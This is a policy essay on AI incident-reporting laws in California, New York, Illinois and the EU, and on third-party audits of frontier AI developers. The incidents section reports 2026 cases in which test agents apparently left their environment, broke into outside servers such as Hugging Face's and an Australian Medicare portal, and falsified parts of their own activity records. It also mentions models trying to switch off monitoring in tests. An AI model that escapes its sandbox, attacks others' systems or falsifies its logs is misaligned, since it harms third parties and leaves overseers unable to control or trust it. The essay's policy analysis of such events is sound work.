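SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The reporting duty covers every developer of a *frontier model*, which the law defines as a general model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and is not limited to large frontier developers. *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

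1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or evaded control.
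3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

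New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect in January 2027. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), by two researchers at the Institute for Law and AI, points out that all three states define a critical safety incident identically. New York's deadline is shorter, at 72 hours, according to a November 2026 report in The Paypers. The shorter deadline does not affect events that fall outside the definition.

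The EU's definition of a "serious incident" is much broader. It covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one death, serious harm to one person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Two articles of the AI Act use this definition.

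| Provision | Who reports | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |

The dates for Article 73 are later because the 2026 amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in July. Until those duties apply, Article 73 has little to apply to. Its normal reporting deadline is 15 days, shortened to ten for a death and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

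Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and several other developers have signed, gives more detail. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarizes the code's deadlines as 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the problem is resolved. Reports under the code must describe the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause. A report under SB 53 only has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description, and state whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model.

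Some ordinary incidents show how much the American and European definitions differ. Wei and Heim mention the first two as real cases. The entries are interpretations of the legal texts, and no court has ruled on them.

| Event | The three state laws | The EU definition |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps criminals steal $25.6 million | Not reportable | Probably serious harm to property |
| AI accidentally deletes all of a company's code | Not reportable | Possibly serious harm to property |
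| A chatbot contributes to one person's suicide | Probably not reportable | Reportable if the link is established |
| A hiring system rejects applicants because of their race | Not reportable | Reportable as a breach of rights |
| Thieves copy a model's weights, but nobody is hurt | Not reportable | Unclear without further harm |

### Why a high threshold teaches little

Some thresholds in the state laws are lower than 50 deaths. One injury is enough if a developer has lost control of a model or someone has stolen it. But injuries from those causes are rare, and the more common harms in the table fall outside all four categories. So California should expect few or no reports in most years.

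Legislators can learn little about a rare danger from an absence of reports. Ten years without a catastrophe would rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, only a yearly chance above about 26%. The true chance might be 0.1% or 10%. Legislators can learn much more from more frequent events. Suppose developers reported 80 serious near misses one year and 53 the next, after improving their controls. A fall of a third would be unlikely to happen by chance, so legislators would have early evidence that something had improved, provided that companies were reporting as carefully as before.

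The lack of reports also affects the politics of the law. After several quiet years, an official defending SB 53's reporting duty could not point to any fault it had helped fix. The duty puts almost no burden on developers while they have nothing to report, so they may not fight it, and it could last a long time. But even if it stayed in force, the state would not gain experienced analysts or developers used to working with them.

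SB 53 does require other regular reports. Large frontier developers must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, and must publish a safety report with each new model. Incident reports would add a record of actual events to these documents, which mostly describe what companies think might happen.

CalMatters (2025) reported other complaints about the law's scope, including that its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out discrimination and disinformation. Covering those everyday harms as well would require separate categories and analysts who understand each one.

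The EU's definition, by contrast, covers everyday harm well, but its drafters wrote it for an AI *system*, the finished product that people use. Article 55 applies it to developers of the *model* inside the product. A model's developer may never learn that a customer's medical chatbot gave someone fatal advice. If it does learn, it may not know whether the fault lay in the model or in what the customer built around it. The definition also requires harm, so a developer could discover alarming behaviour in its own laboratory and have no serious incident to report.

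The code of practice partly deals with both problems. Signatories must look for incidents in the media, research and public databases, and give customers and users a way to report incidents to them. The code also sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches that involve a model. These requirements don't bind every company, because one that hasn't signed can try to comply with Article 55 in some other way.

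### The OpenAI incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. As KQED reported, Hugging Face noticed and stopped the break-in without OpenAI's help. OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own tests until some days later. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its agents were responsible.

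Other incidents then came to light. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, Reuters linked OpenAI to the hijacking of a German website in May, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their systems had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations. Information Age reported in November that an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

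| Incident | When it happened | Who learned of it, and when | Reportable under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | June and July | The public, from Hugging Face on 16 July and OpenAI on 21 July | No, according to the state |
| German website | May | The public, from Reuters, months later | No, according to Mission Local |
| Australian Medicare portal | June | The Australian government, in September | Probably not, since the direct effects were minor |

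California's was the only one of the three state laws in force at the time. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Three of the four categories clearly didn't apply, because nobody had died or been injured and the damage was far below $1 billion.

The fourth category, deception, was harder to judge. In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but that nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The test was meant to measure hacking ability, so it arguably wasn't "designed to elicit" deception. The hardest condition to meet was that the incident show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

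In late August, after the state had given its view, the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that agents had falsified parts of their own activity records. This strengthens the case that the agents deceived OpenAI, but it doesn't settle whether the incident showed a greater risk of mass death or enormous damage. A developer or an official can hardly judge such a condition without an investigation, which is what a report is supposed to prompt.

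The state might not have learned much from a report within 15 days either. OpenAI could have complied with a short, plain description, whereas the outside investigators published far more. But according to Mission Local, OpenAI limited the investigators to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to judge OpenAI's safeguards or its response.

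OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed incidents that SB 53 did not cover, so a wider reporting duty would have added only earlier notice and the details that the companies preferred to leave out. The Australian case suggests that earlier notice can matter. A government that learns of a breach within 15 days can check its records and close the gap about two months sooner than one that waits from June until September. But SB 53 doesn't require developers to tell the victim. The state may pass a report to other state agencies or the federal government, but the law doesn't mention foreign governments or the company whose servers an agent attacked.

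Europe's rules may have covered the Hugging Face attack better, because the code's five-day deadline applies to serious cybersecurity breaches. It is less clear how the code treats an unreleased model in an internal test. Reports to the AI Office are confidential, so outsiders can't easily find out whether OpenAI filed one.

California hasn't published a count of the incident reports it has received, and the web page where companies and the public can file them, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, gives no figures. The first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, and the state's register of official reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* (State of California), lists none as filed. The summary will contain only anonymized, combined information. If it shows no incidents, readers won't know whether none occurred or companies failed to report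 them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

A much larger number has come out through a lawsuit. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state's complaint alleges OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If so, one company had dozens of events to learn from while the state's reporting law may have produced no reports.

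### Proposals to include near misses

Arnold and Llerena would make developers report theft of a model or loss of control over it, even when no harm results. Because terms such as "deception" are hard to prove, they would base reporting on whether an event is likely to change what the government or the public understands about the risks. Such events could include an unexpected result, an advanced ability in biology or hacking, or a failure of safety controls, even in an unreleased model.

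This trigger suits a reporting system meant for learning from incidents, but it is vague. A developer could decide that there was nothing new to learn from an embarrassing event, or report every odd result to be safe. Arnold and Llerena therefore want to empower an agency to write detailed rules and revise them as some kinds of incident become familiar. Agency rules are easier to adapt than statutes, but also easier for a new administration to withdraw. Legislators could reduce that risk by putting the basic duty to report near misses in the statute and leaving the list of examples to the agency.

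Under the proposal, officials could also demand details after a serious incident, such as how the developer detected it, how long that took and when it warned those affected. The government would share findings with legislators, federal agencies, allied countries and companies that might have the same weakness.

Much of the everyday benefit would come from that last step. Human criminals can usually exploit the same software flaws that an AI agent exploits. If the AI's developer reports a flaw and the software's maker fixes it, everyone who uses the software benefits, including people who think AI will never cause a catastrophe.

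An earlier California bill, SB 1047, came closer to covering near misses. It would have required reports of certain events that demonstrably increased the risk of severe harm, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local he believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. That seems likely, though OpenAI could have disputed whether the attack increased the risk enough to require a report.

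The 2026 incidents changed some positions. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 18 September, Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026). The order gave state officials until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, including a definition of critical safety incidents that would cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents" like those recently reported.

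*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the result on 18 November. The officials recommended expanded incident reporting, independent testing, and a power for the state to order the emergency shutdown of a model. These recommendations do not change SB 53's definition, which the legislature would have to amend. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so another governor will decide whether to sign any amendment.

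### What wider reporting would cost

A wider duty would bring in many trivial reports. If developers sent 1,000 near misses a year, each costing $5,000 in staff and legal time, and the state employed 20 analysts at $250,000 each, the total cost would be $10 million a year. In the American hospital study, one report in eight led to a change. If only one in 50 did so here, because near misses are often minor, the system would produce 20 changes a year. Each would have to prevent an average of $500,000 in everyday harm for the system to break even without counting any benefit from preventing catastrophes.

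That is plausible for changes that reach many users, since a single theft of the kind Wei and Heim mention cost $25.6 million. But if companies sent 10,000 reports to the same 20 analysts, each analyst would have less than half an hour per report after meetings and holidays, and the extra reports might produce no extra changes.

The half-hour figure assumes that analysts spend most of the year investigating the most serious cases, which leaves each a little under 250 hours for a first reading of 500 reports. Developers' own costs would rise to $50 million. Arnold and Llerena suggest ways to limit the burden. Developers could send a simple notice at first and a full account only after they had dealt with the problem or if officials asked for one. They could also combine less urgent events in periodic reports. Officials would have to avoid judging the system by the number of reports, for the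 same reason that safety inspectors shouldn't seek out easy inspections.

Legal exposure is harder to reduce. California sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair business practices and for creating a public nuisance, and its complaint uses the company's own statement about losing control of its agents. Lawyers at other companies may conclude that saying less is safer. But the state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and withholding details, so saying less carries legal risks too. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified affected organizations, and that every major AI laboratory had the same problem.

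The founder of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI harms, argues in an essay on its site that progress is likely to stall unless companies bring their legal and engineering departments closer together. Engineers want to share faults so that others can avoid them, but lawyers worry that an opponent could use the written record in court.

In aviation, near-miss reports go to an agency that doesn't punish anyone. A state could do something similar by barring regulators from using a near-miss report as evidence for a fine, but letting them prove the same facts with other evidence. Companies would still be liable to people they had harmed. The protection would have to cover only prompt and complete reports, or a developer could file a vague notice to shield itself from an investigation.

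A report of an unrepaired flaw would also help criminals, and a state office holding dozens of these reports would be an attractive target. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law and requires officials to consider trade secrets and security before sharing them. These restrictions also keep other companies from receiving useful warnings. Software security researchers have long handled this conflict by telling the maker of a faulty product first and publishing the details after a repair is available. An AI reporting office could do the same, and immediately send a private warning to anyone already under attack.

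Even a well-designed reporting duty depends on developers looking for incidents. SB 53's 15-day deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its agents poorly will have less to report than a careful competitor. Arnold and Llerena warn of a similar problem with risk assessments. If a company must report only when it carries out an assessment, it has a reason to skip the assessment or do it badly. They recommend minimum requirements for assessments, and minimum standards for monitoring and record-keeping would help for the same reason, although officials would need staff with enough technical skill to tell whether a developer was meeting them.

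## Third-party audits of AI developers

A state that lacks the staff to judge a developer's monitoring can require the developer to hire an outside auditor who is able to. Suppose an AI company promises that two employees will approve every transfer of a model's weights. An audit of that promise has six parts.

1. The auditor needs criteria, which here are the company's own two-person rule.
2. The company gives the auditor access to its transfer logs, documents and staff.
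3. The auditor tests the rule by picking 50 of the year's transfers and looking for both approvals.
4. If three of them had only one approval, the auditor forms an opinion on how serious that is and writes a report.
5. The company or a regulator publishes some of the report.
6. A bad result has a consequence. The company tightens its system, a customer leaves, or the state seeks a fine.

Testing a sample is a good way to find bad habits. If employees skip the second approval in 5% of transfers, a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one lapse. But if a thief made one unapproved transfer among 1,000, a sample of that size would miss it 95% of the time. Software could check every transfer in the log, but it would miss any that the thief had kept out of the log. An auditor is therefore more likely to catch everyday carelessness than the rare, deliberate act that could lead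 to a catastrophe.

A company can also follow a bad rule perfectly. Outside reviewers may be answering any of three questions, and the answers can differ.

| Question | What the reviewer examines | Example of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company keep its promises? | Its conduct, against its own safety framework | Yes, two people approved every transfer |
| Are the promises good enough? | The framework, against what experts know about the danger | No, an AI agent with an administrator's access could copy the weights without asking anyone |
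| Is the model safe? | The model's behaviour in tests | It tried to switch off its monitoring in two tests out of 1,000 |

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should verify a company's claims and evaluate its systems and practices against outside standards. They describe four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, the second is their recommended near-term goal for the leading developers, and the top two are not yet feasible. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models. The paper has nearly 50 authors, several from organizations that already evaluate AI models and could expect more work if governments required audits.

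### What independent checking has achieved

The best experiment on auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which has required its more polluting factories to hire outside auditors since 1996. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) per audit, while a proper audit would typically have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

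In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed the audit system for a random half of 473 plants. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more.

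Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. The new system cut such false reports by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution at the plants that could not replace it. This suggests that the firms already knew how to do an honest audit.

Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Part of that figure comes from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Almost all the improvement came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties. Plants at more than ten times the limit usually faced closure or loss of electricity, while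 those just over it rarely did. Plants therefore cut pollution mainly when the regulator was likely to act on an honest report.

Government inspections have also reduced ordinary harm. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected California workplaces with 409 similar ones. Injury rates fell by 9.4% more at the inspected sites, with a margin of error from 2.1% to 17.7%, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign of lost jobs or sales.

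Inspectors picked the workplaces at random from a list that the researchers did not have, so the researchers had to build their own comparison group. For this reason, the Department of Labor rated the study's causal evidence as moderate. The inspectors were also public officials with legal powers, so a private auditor might achieve less.

Financial auditing is the closest parallel to an AI safety audit. After frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It requires larger public companies to pay an outside auditor to examine their internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors and fraud in the accounts, every year, whether or not there has been another scandal. More than 20 years later, researchers still disagree about whether these audits are worth the money.

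*Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) studied small companies exempt from the audit. Between 2007 and 2014, the exemption saved them $388 million in audit fees. But some had weak controls that they neither disclosed nor fixed, which lowered their operating performance by $719 million. Investors also learned of the problems late, which delayed a $935 million fall in market value. That delay mostly shifted losses from one group of shareholders to another, so the $719 million is the better measure of the harm.

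The fee savings understate what the exemption was worth, because an audit also takes up staff time. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, cites survey data in which auditors' fees made up almost half the total cost of complying with the internal-control rules. If exempt companies had saved the other half too, their savings would have been about $800 million, slightly more than the $719 million. The actual savings must have been lower, since these companies still had to assess their own controls. On these figures, the audits would have roughly broken even or returned somewhat more than they cost.

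Jenny McCallen and three co-authors reached a less favourable conclusion by comparing companies just above and just below the size at which the audit becomes compulsory. They report on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that the companies that had to comply had 50% higher audit fees and 25% higher overheads, and that these companies' accounts were no more reliable by any measure they tried. If overheads really rose that much, the audits cost far more than Ge and colleagues counted. The GAO found a smaller increase in fees, a median of 13% or $219,000, when a company first became subject to the audit.

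The audits may also reduce innovation at young companies of any size, according to evidence reported in testimony to the House Financial Services Committee (2025). Legislators usually protect small firms by exempting them, but such an exemption would not cover the largest AI developers, some of which are also young.

Checking worked best in these studies when the checker did not depend on the company for the next contract and an authority was ready to act on a bad result. Sarbanes-Oxley left companies paying their own auditors, but it created a board to inspect the auditors' work. Auditors seem to do more when someone is checking them. McCallen and her co-authors found that spending on the audits dropped in 2009 and 2010 and rose again after regulators turned their attention back to them.

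### What Illinois requires

Illinois was the first American state to require audits of AI developers. The General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies the requirement only to large frontier developers. Each must hire a third party to audit its compliance every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies.

The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The developer must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It may require the auditor to read sensitive files on the developer's premises and take no copies.

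The auditor's report must say whether the developer has substantially complied, and describe any material departures from the requirements and the reasons for them. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The report has to describe the audit methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions, but must describe and justify them as far as secrecy allows. The attorney general also has a right only to a copy with redactions.

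The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has followed its *frontier AI framework*, its written plan for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, such as the security of unreleased weights and the dangers of using models inside the company. But the Act does not set a minimum standard for most of them, so a company could pass the audit by keeping weak promises.

Lawyers describe the audit's scope differently. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it covers the developer's obligations under the Act. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* refers only to the framework requirements. The Act's wording supports the narrower reading, since it limits the audit to the section that contains the framework and the related publications. The duty to report incidents is in another section, so an auditor would check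 whether the developer has a process for handling critical incidents, but perhaps not whether it reported them.

Gujarat's experience shows where the Illinois system is weak.

| Feature | Gujarat's old system | Gujarat's experiment | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant, at a price it negotiates | A central pool, at a flat rate | The developer, whatever the result |
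| Limit on using the same auditor | Three years in a row | The plant has no choice | None |
| Checks on the auditor's work | Very few | Repeats of 20% of readings | None |
| Penalty for an inaccurate auditor | Loss of certification, in theory | Lower pay in the second year | None in the Act |
| Penalty for the company | Fines or closure | The same | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |

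The Gujarat audit system failed even though its rules had stronger safeguards against lenient auditors than SB 315 has. Illinois has the advantage of publicity, because the press and rival researchers will read the reports on a handful of famous companies, and an auditor who signs a careless report could lose other clients. But outsiders cannot judge findings that the developer has redacted.

The fines are also small. A first penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million a year. The attorney general can seek a fine if a developer breaks its own framework, which gives an honest audit report some force but also gives developers a reason to write commitments too vague to break.

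### How the duty became law

Earlier versions of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also required audits, with California's starting in 2030. Legislators removed both requirements before the bills became law but kept the duties to publish safety information and report incidents. Technology trade groups had opposed the bills, mainly because of the cost and the prospect of different rules in each state. Audits are the easiest part of such a bill to give up because they cost developers more than publishing a document they have already written.

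The Illinois bill passed much more easily, by 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House in May 2026, with sponsors from both parties, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, despite what Levi and colleagues describe as the Trump administration's strong opposition to any state regulation of AI developers.

OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the bill, although OpenAI had opposed SB 53 the year before. The bill's terms suggest some likely reasons. Both companies already published safety frameworks and had worked with outside evaluators, so an audit against their own promises would cost them little extra. The audit requirement would also apply to competitors that had promised less. Companies had until 2028 to prepare, and they could follow an equivalent federal law instead if Congress passed one. The incidents at Hugging Face and elsewhere cannot explain the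 companies' support, because the bill passed about two months before the public heard of them.

That last provision may help preserve the audits. Morrison Foerster notes that the Illinois clause requires a federal substitute to include audits, while the corresponding clauses in California and New York do not. Congress could still override state law directly. The long delay before 2028 is also a weakness, since the EPA withdrew its audit requirement for chemical plants during a similar wait.

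### Whether anyone can do the work

SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have such standards, but nobody has yet written an accepted set for frontier AI. No organization licenses AI safety auditors, and many of the people with the right skills work for the developers or know those who do. Opponents can reasonably say that the law requires a service that hardly exists, and that companies will buy certificates from whoever offers them.

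Supporters reply that an auditing profession will not develop until someone has to pay for it. Financial auditing offers some precedent. The oversight board created by Sarbanes-Oxley issued its first standard for internal-control audits in 2004, then replaced it in 2007 to remove procedures it considered unnecessary. Auditors learned by doing the work, although their profession was already large and old. Brundage and colleagues would speed up the development of AI auditing with an accreditation programme and a body that could discipline auditors, as the Sarbanes-Oxley board does.

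The objection is much stronger for some parts of an audit than for others. Any competent security auditor can check whether two people approved a transfer, or whether the person in charge of safety has the authority the company says they have. Judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon takes rare expertise. The shortage may matter less in 2028 than critics expect, because SB 315 mainly requires auditors to check compliance, which is less than they would need to do to assess safety.

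If good auditors are scarce, bad ones could still end up doing the audits. In Gujarat, the clearest warning sign of bad auditing was that audits sold for less than the cost of taking the measurements. Illinois could look for a similar sign by requiring developers to disclose what they paid for each audit and how many days the auditor spent on site.

### What outside reviewers found in 2026

Developers have already let outsiders examine some of their safety work. The most active reviewer is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. In early 2026 it ran a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

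METR has also reviewed Anthropic's published risk reports several times. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this claim. In May, METR (2026) published an updated review alongside the original and said it expected Anthropic to change the public report.

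Anthropic's next report came out in August, and METR reviewed two sections of it under different terms.

| Published | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over the text | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 October | Only the internal version of the report | Could veto or redact, and did neither | Risk from misaligned models was probably low, but the report was far from enough to rule it out |
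| 5 November | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information | Risk from automated research was low, but models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold |
| 5 November, separate assessment of research speed | Extensive internal data | Redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative | AI was probably speeding up Anthropic's progress substantially |

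In their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They had less confidence in the company's safeguards. Examples in the internal version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. That would be useful to know even in a year without a catastrophe, because companies use the same monitoring to stop agents that delete files or break into other firms' systems.

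The reviewers had much more access in November. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had announced on 15 October that a METR team would get access like an employee's. The company compared the six reviewers to the examiners who work inside banks, and said it could require narrow redactions but could not veto their reports. METR used this kind of access in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) to question whether the company had applied its own threshold correctly. A compliance auditor would have to check this too, because many of a company's promises take effect only when a model crosses a threshold.

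Greater access for auditors did not let the public see more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and describe in general terms what was missing. Anthropic's concern is serious, because publishing a method for faster AI development could itself be dangerous, but the removal means readers have to take METR's word for its conclusions.

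Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check, and that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges notes that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

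METR is willing to publish unfavourable findings, which is some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. The point about authority is harder to answer, because a bank cannot send its examiners away when it dislikes their report. SB 315 would only partly solve this, since it would require a developer to always have an auditor but allow it to choose a different one every year.

OpenAI announced similar arrangements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). It signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a specific scope of work. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Having four assessors makes it harder to silence criticism by dropping one, but the most worrying question could fall outside every assessor's scope.

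These reviews show that outsiders with good access find real weaknesses, and that companies sometimes respond. Five days after METR's November reviews, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected of future models rather than what it had observed in current ones, so METR's criticism may not have been the cause. But all of this was voluntary, and the companies that invite reviewers are probably not the ones that most need an audit.

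### How much an audit is worth in an ordinary year

How useful an audit is in ordinary times depends on which controls the auditor checks. SB 315 covers some controls that are useful in ordinary times, but usually only the parts of those controls that concern catastrophe.

| Control | Use in an ordinary year | Whether SB 315's audit covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | Prevents theft of a valuable product | Yes, for unreleased models |
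| Security of customers' data | Protects customers from fraud | Only where the same systems protect the weights |
| Logs of who used which system | Help trace mistakes and misuse by staff | Probably, as part of security and internal controls |
| Limits on AI agents inside the company | Stop agents from damaging files or attacking other firms | Yes, where the risk could be catastrophic |
| Incident response | Speeds up recovery from breaches and failures | Only for critical safety incidents |
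| Truthful public claims | Help customers choose a product | Only claims about catastrophic risk and the framework |
| Tests for help with biological weapons | None | Yes |

Some benefits will extend beyond catastrophic risks. A company that improves its logs to protect its model weights will also find it easier to investigate an ordinary data breach, and a team that practises for a critical incident will handle a small one better. But a hospital that buys a chatbot mostly wants to know how often it gives wrong answers, and SB 315 does not require the auditor to check this.

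For a rough estimate of the spillover, suppose a developer spends $3 million a year on an audit, including staff time, and has a 10% yearly chance of an ordinary breach or a runaway agent that costs the company and its victims $100 million. If the audit reduces that chance by a tenth, about the same proportion by which California's inspections reduced injuries, it brings $1 million a year in everyday benefits, or a third of its cost.

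If the audits also remove 1% of the risk of a $500 billion catastrophe, the everyday benefits lower the break-even probability from 0.6% to 0.4% a year. If the audits remove only 0.1%, the break-even probability falls from 6% to 4%. Few people's estimates of the danger are precise enough for that difference to change their minds. The effect may be smaller still, because developers already have good reasons to prevent breaches, and business customers often demand security audits from their suppliers without any law. If half the everyday benefit would have come anyway, the break-even probability in the 1% case would be 0.5% instead of 0.4%.

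These inputs are guesses, and a few agents breaking into hospitals or banks could make the everyday losses much larger. Still, an audit that covers only a catastrophe framework probably has a modest everyday benefit, and legislators should not expect that benefit to offset the audit's cost. The case for SB 315 rests mainly on the catastrophe it might help prevent and the information it might give governments.

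Brundage and colleagues propose wider audits, which would do more good in ordinary times by also covering theft of users' data, errors that harm users, and social harms such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. A regulator could require these checks without requiring checks for catastrophic risks, but one audit covering both should cost less than two separate audits. If the audits were combined, managers would need to protect the time for work on catastrophic risks.

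An audit duty can gain political support from audit firms, which earn money from it every year, as well as from the people it is meant to protect. American regulators have proposed to exempt about 60% of the companies that now need an internal-control audit under Sarbanes-Oxley, and the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the auditing industry, has raised concerns about the exemptions. Its members would lose business, so their concern is weak evidence that the audits are worth having. Their support also did not stop Congress and regulators from exempting more companies in 2010, 2012 and 2020. The duty has survived since 2004, but it covers fewer companies than it once did.

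### Federal proposals

No federal law requires audits of AI developers. In a voluntary White House accord that Anthropic mentions in its October announcement, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three larger plans proposed by members of Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

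| Proposal | Main approach | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Evaluators may lack firm criteria |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Says less about what companies do with models internally |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

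The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the arrangement in banking. Government evaluators would not depend on the company for funding or permission to stay, which addresses the main complaint about METR. However, the government would have to compete with AI companies for experts, and a hostile administration could leave the positions unfilled.

None of the three plans would override stronger state laws, so Illinois could keep its audits. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in the autumn, would have overridden much state law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing.

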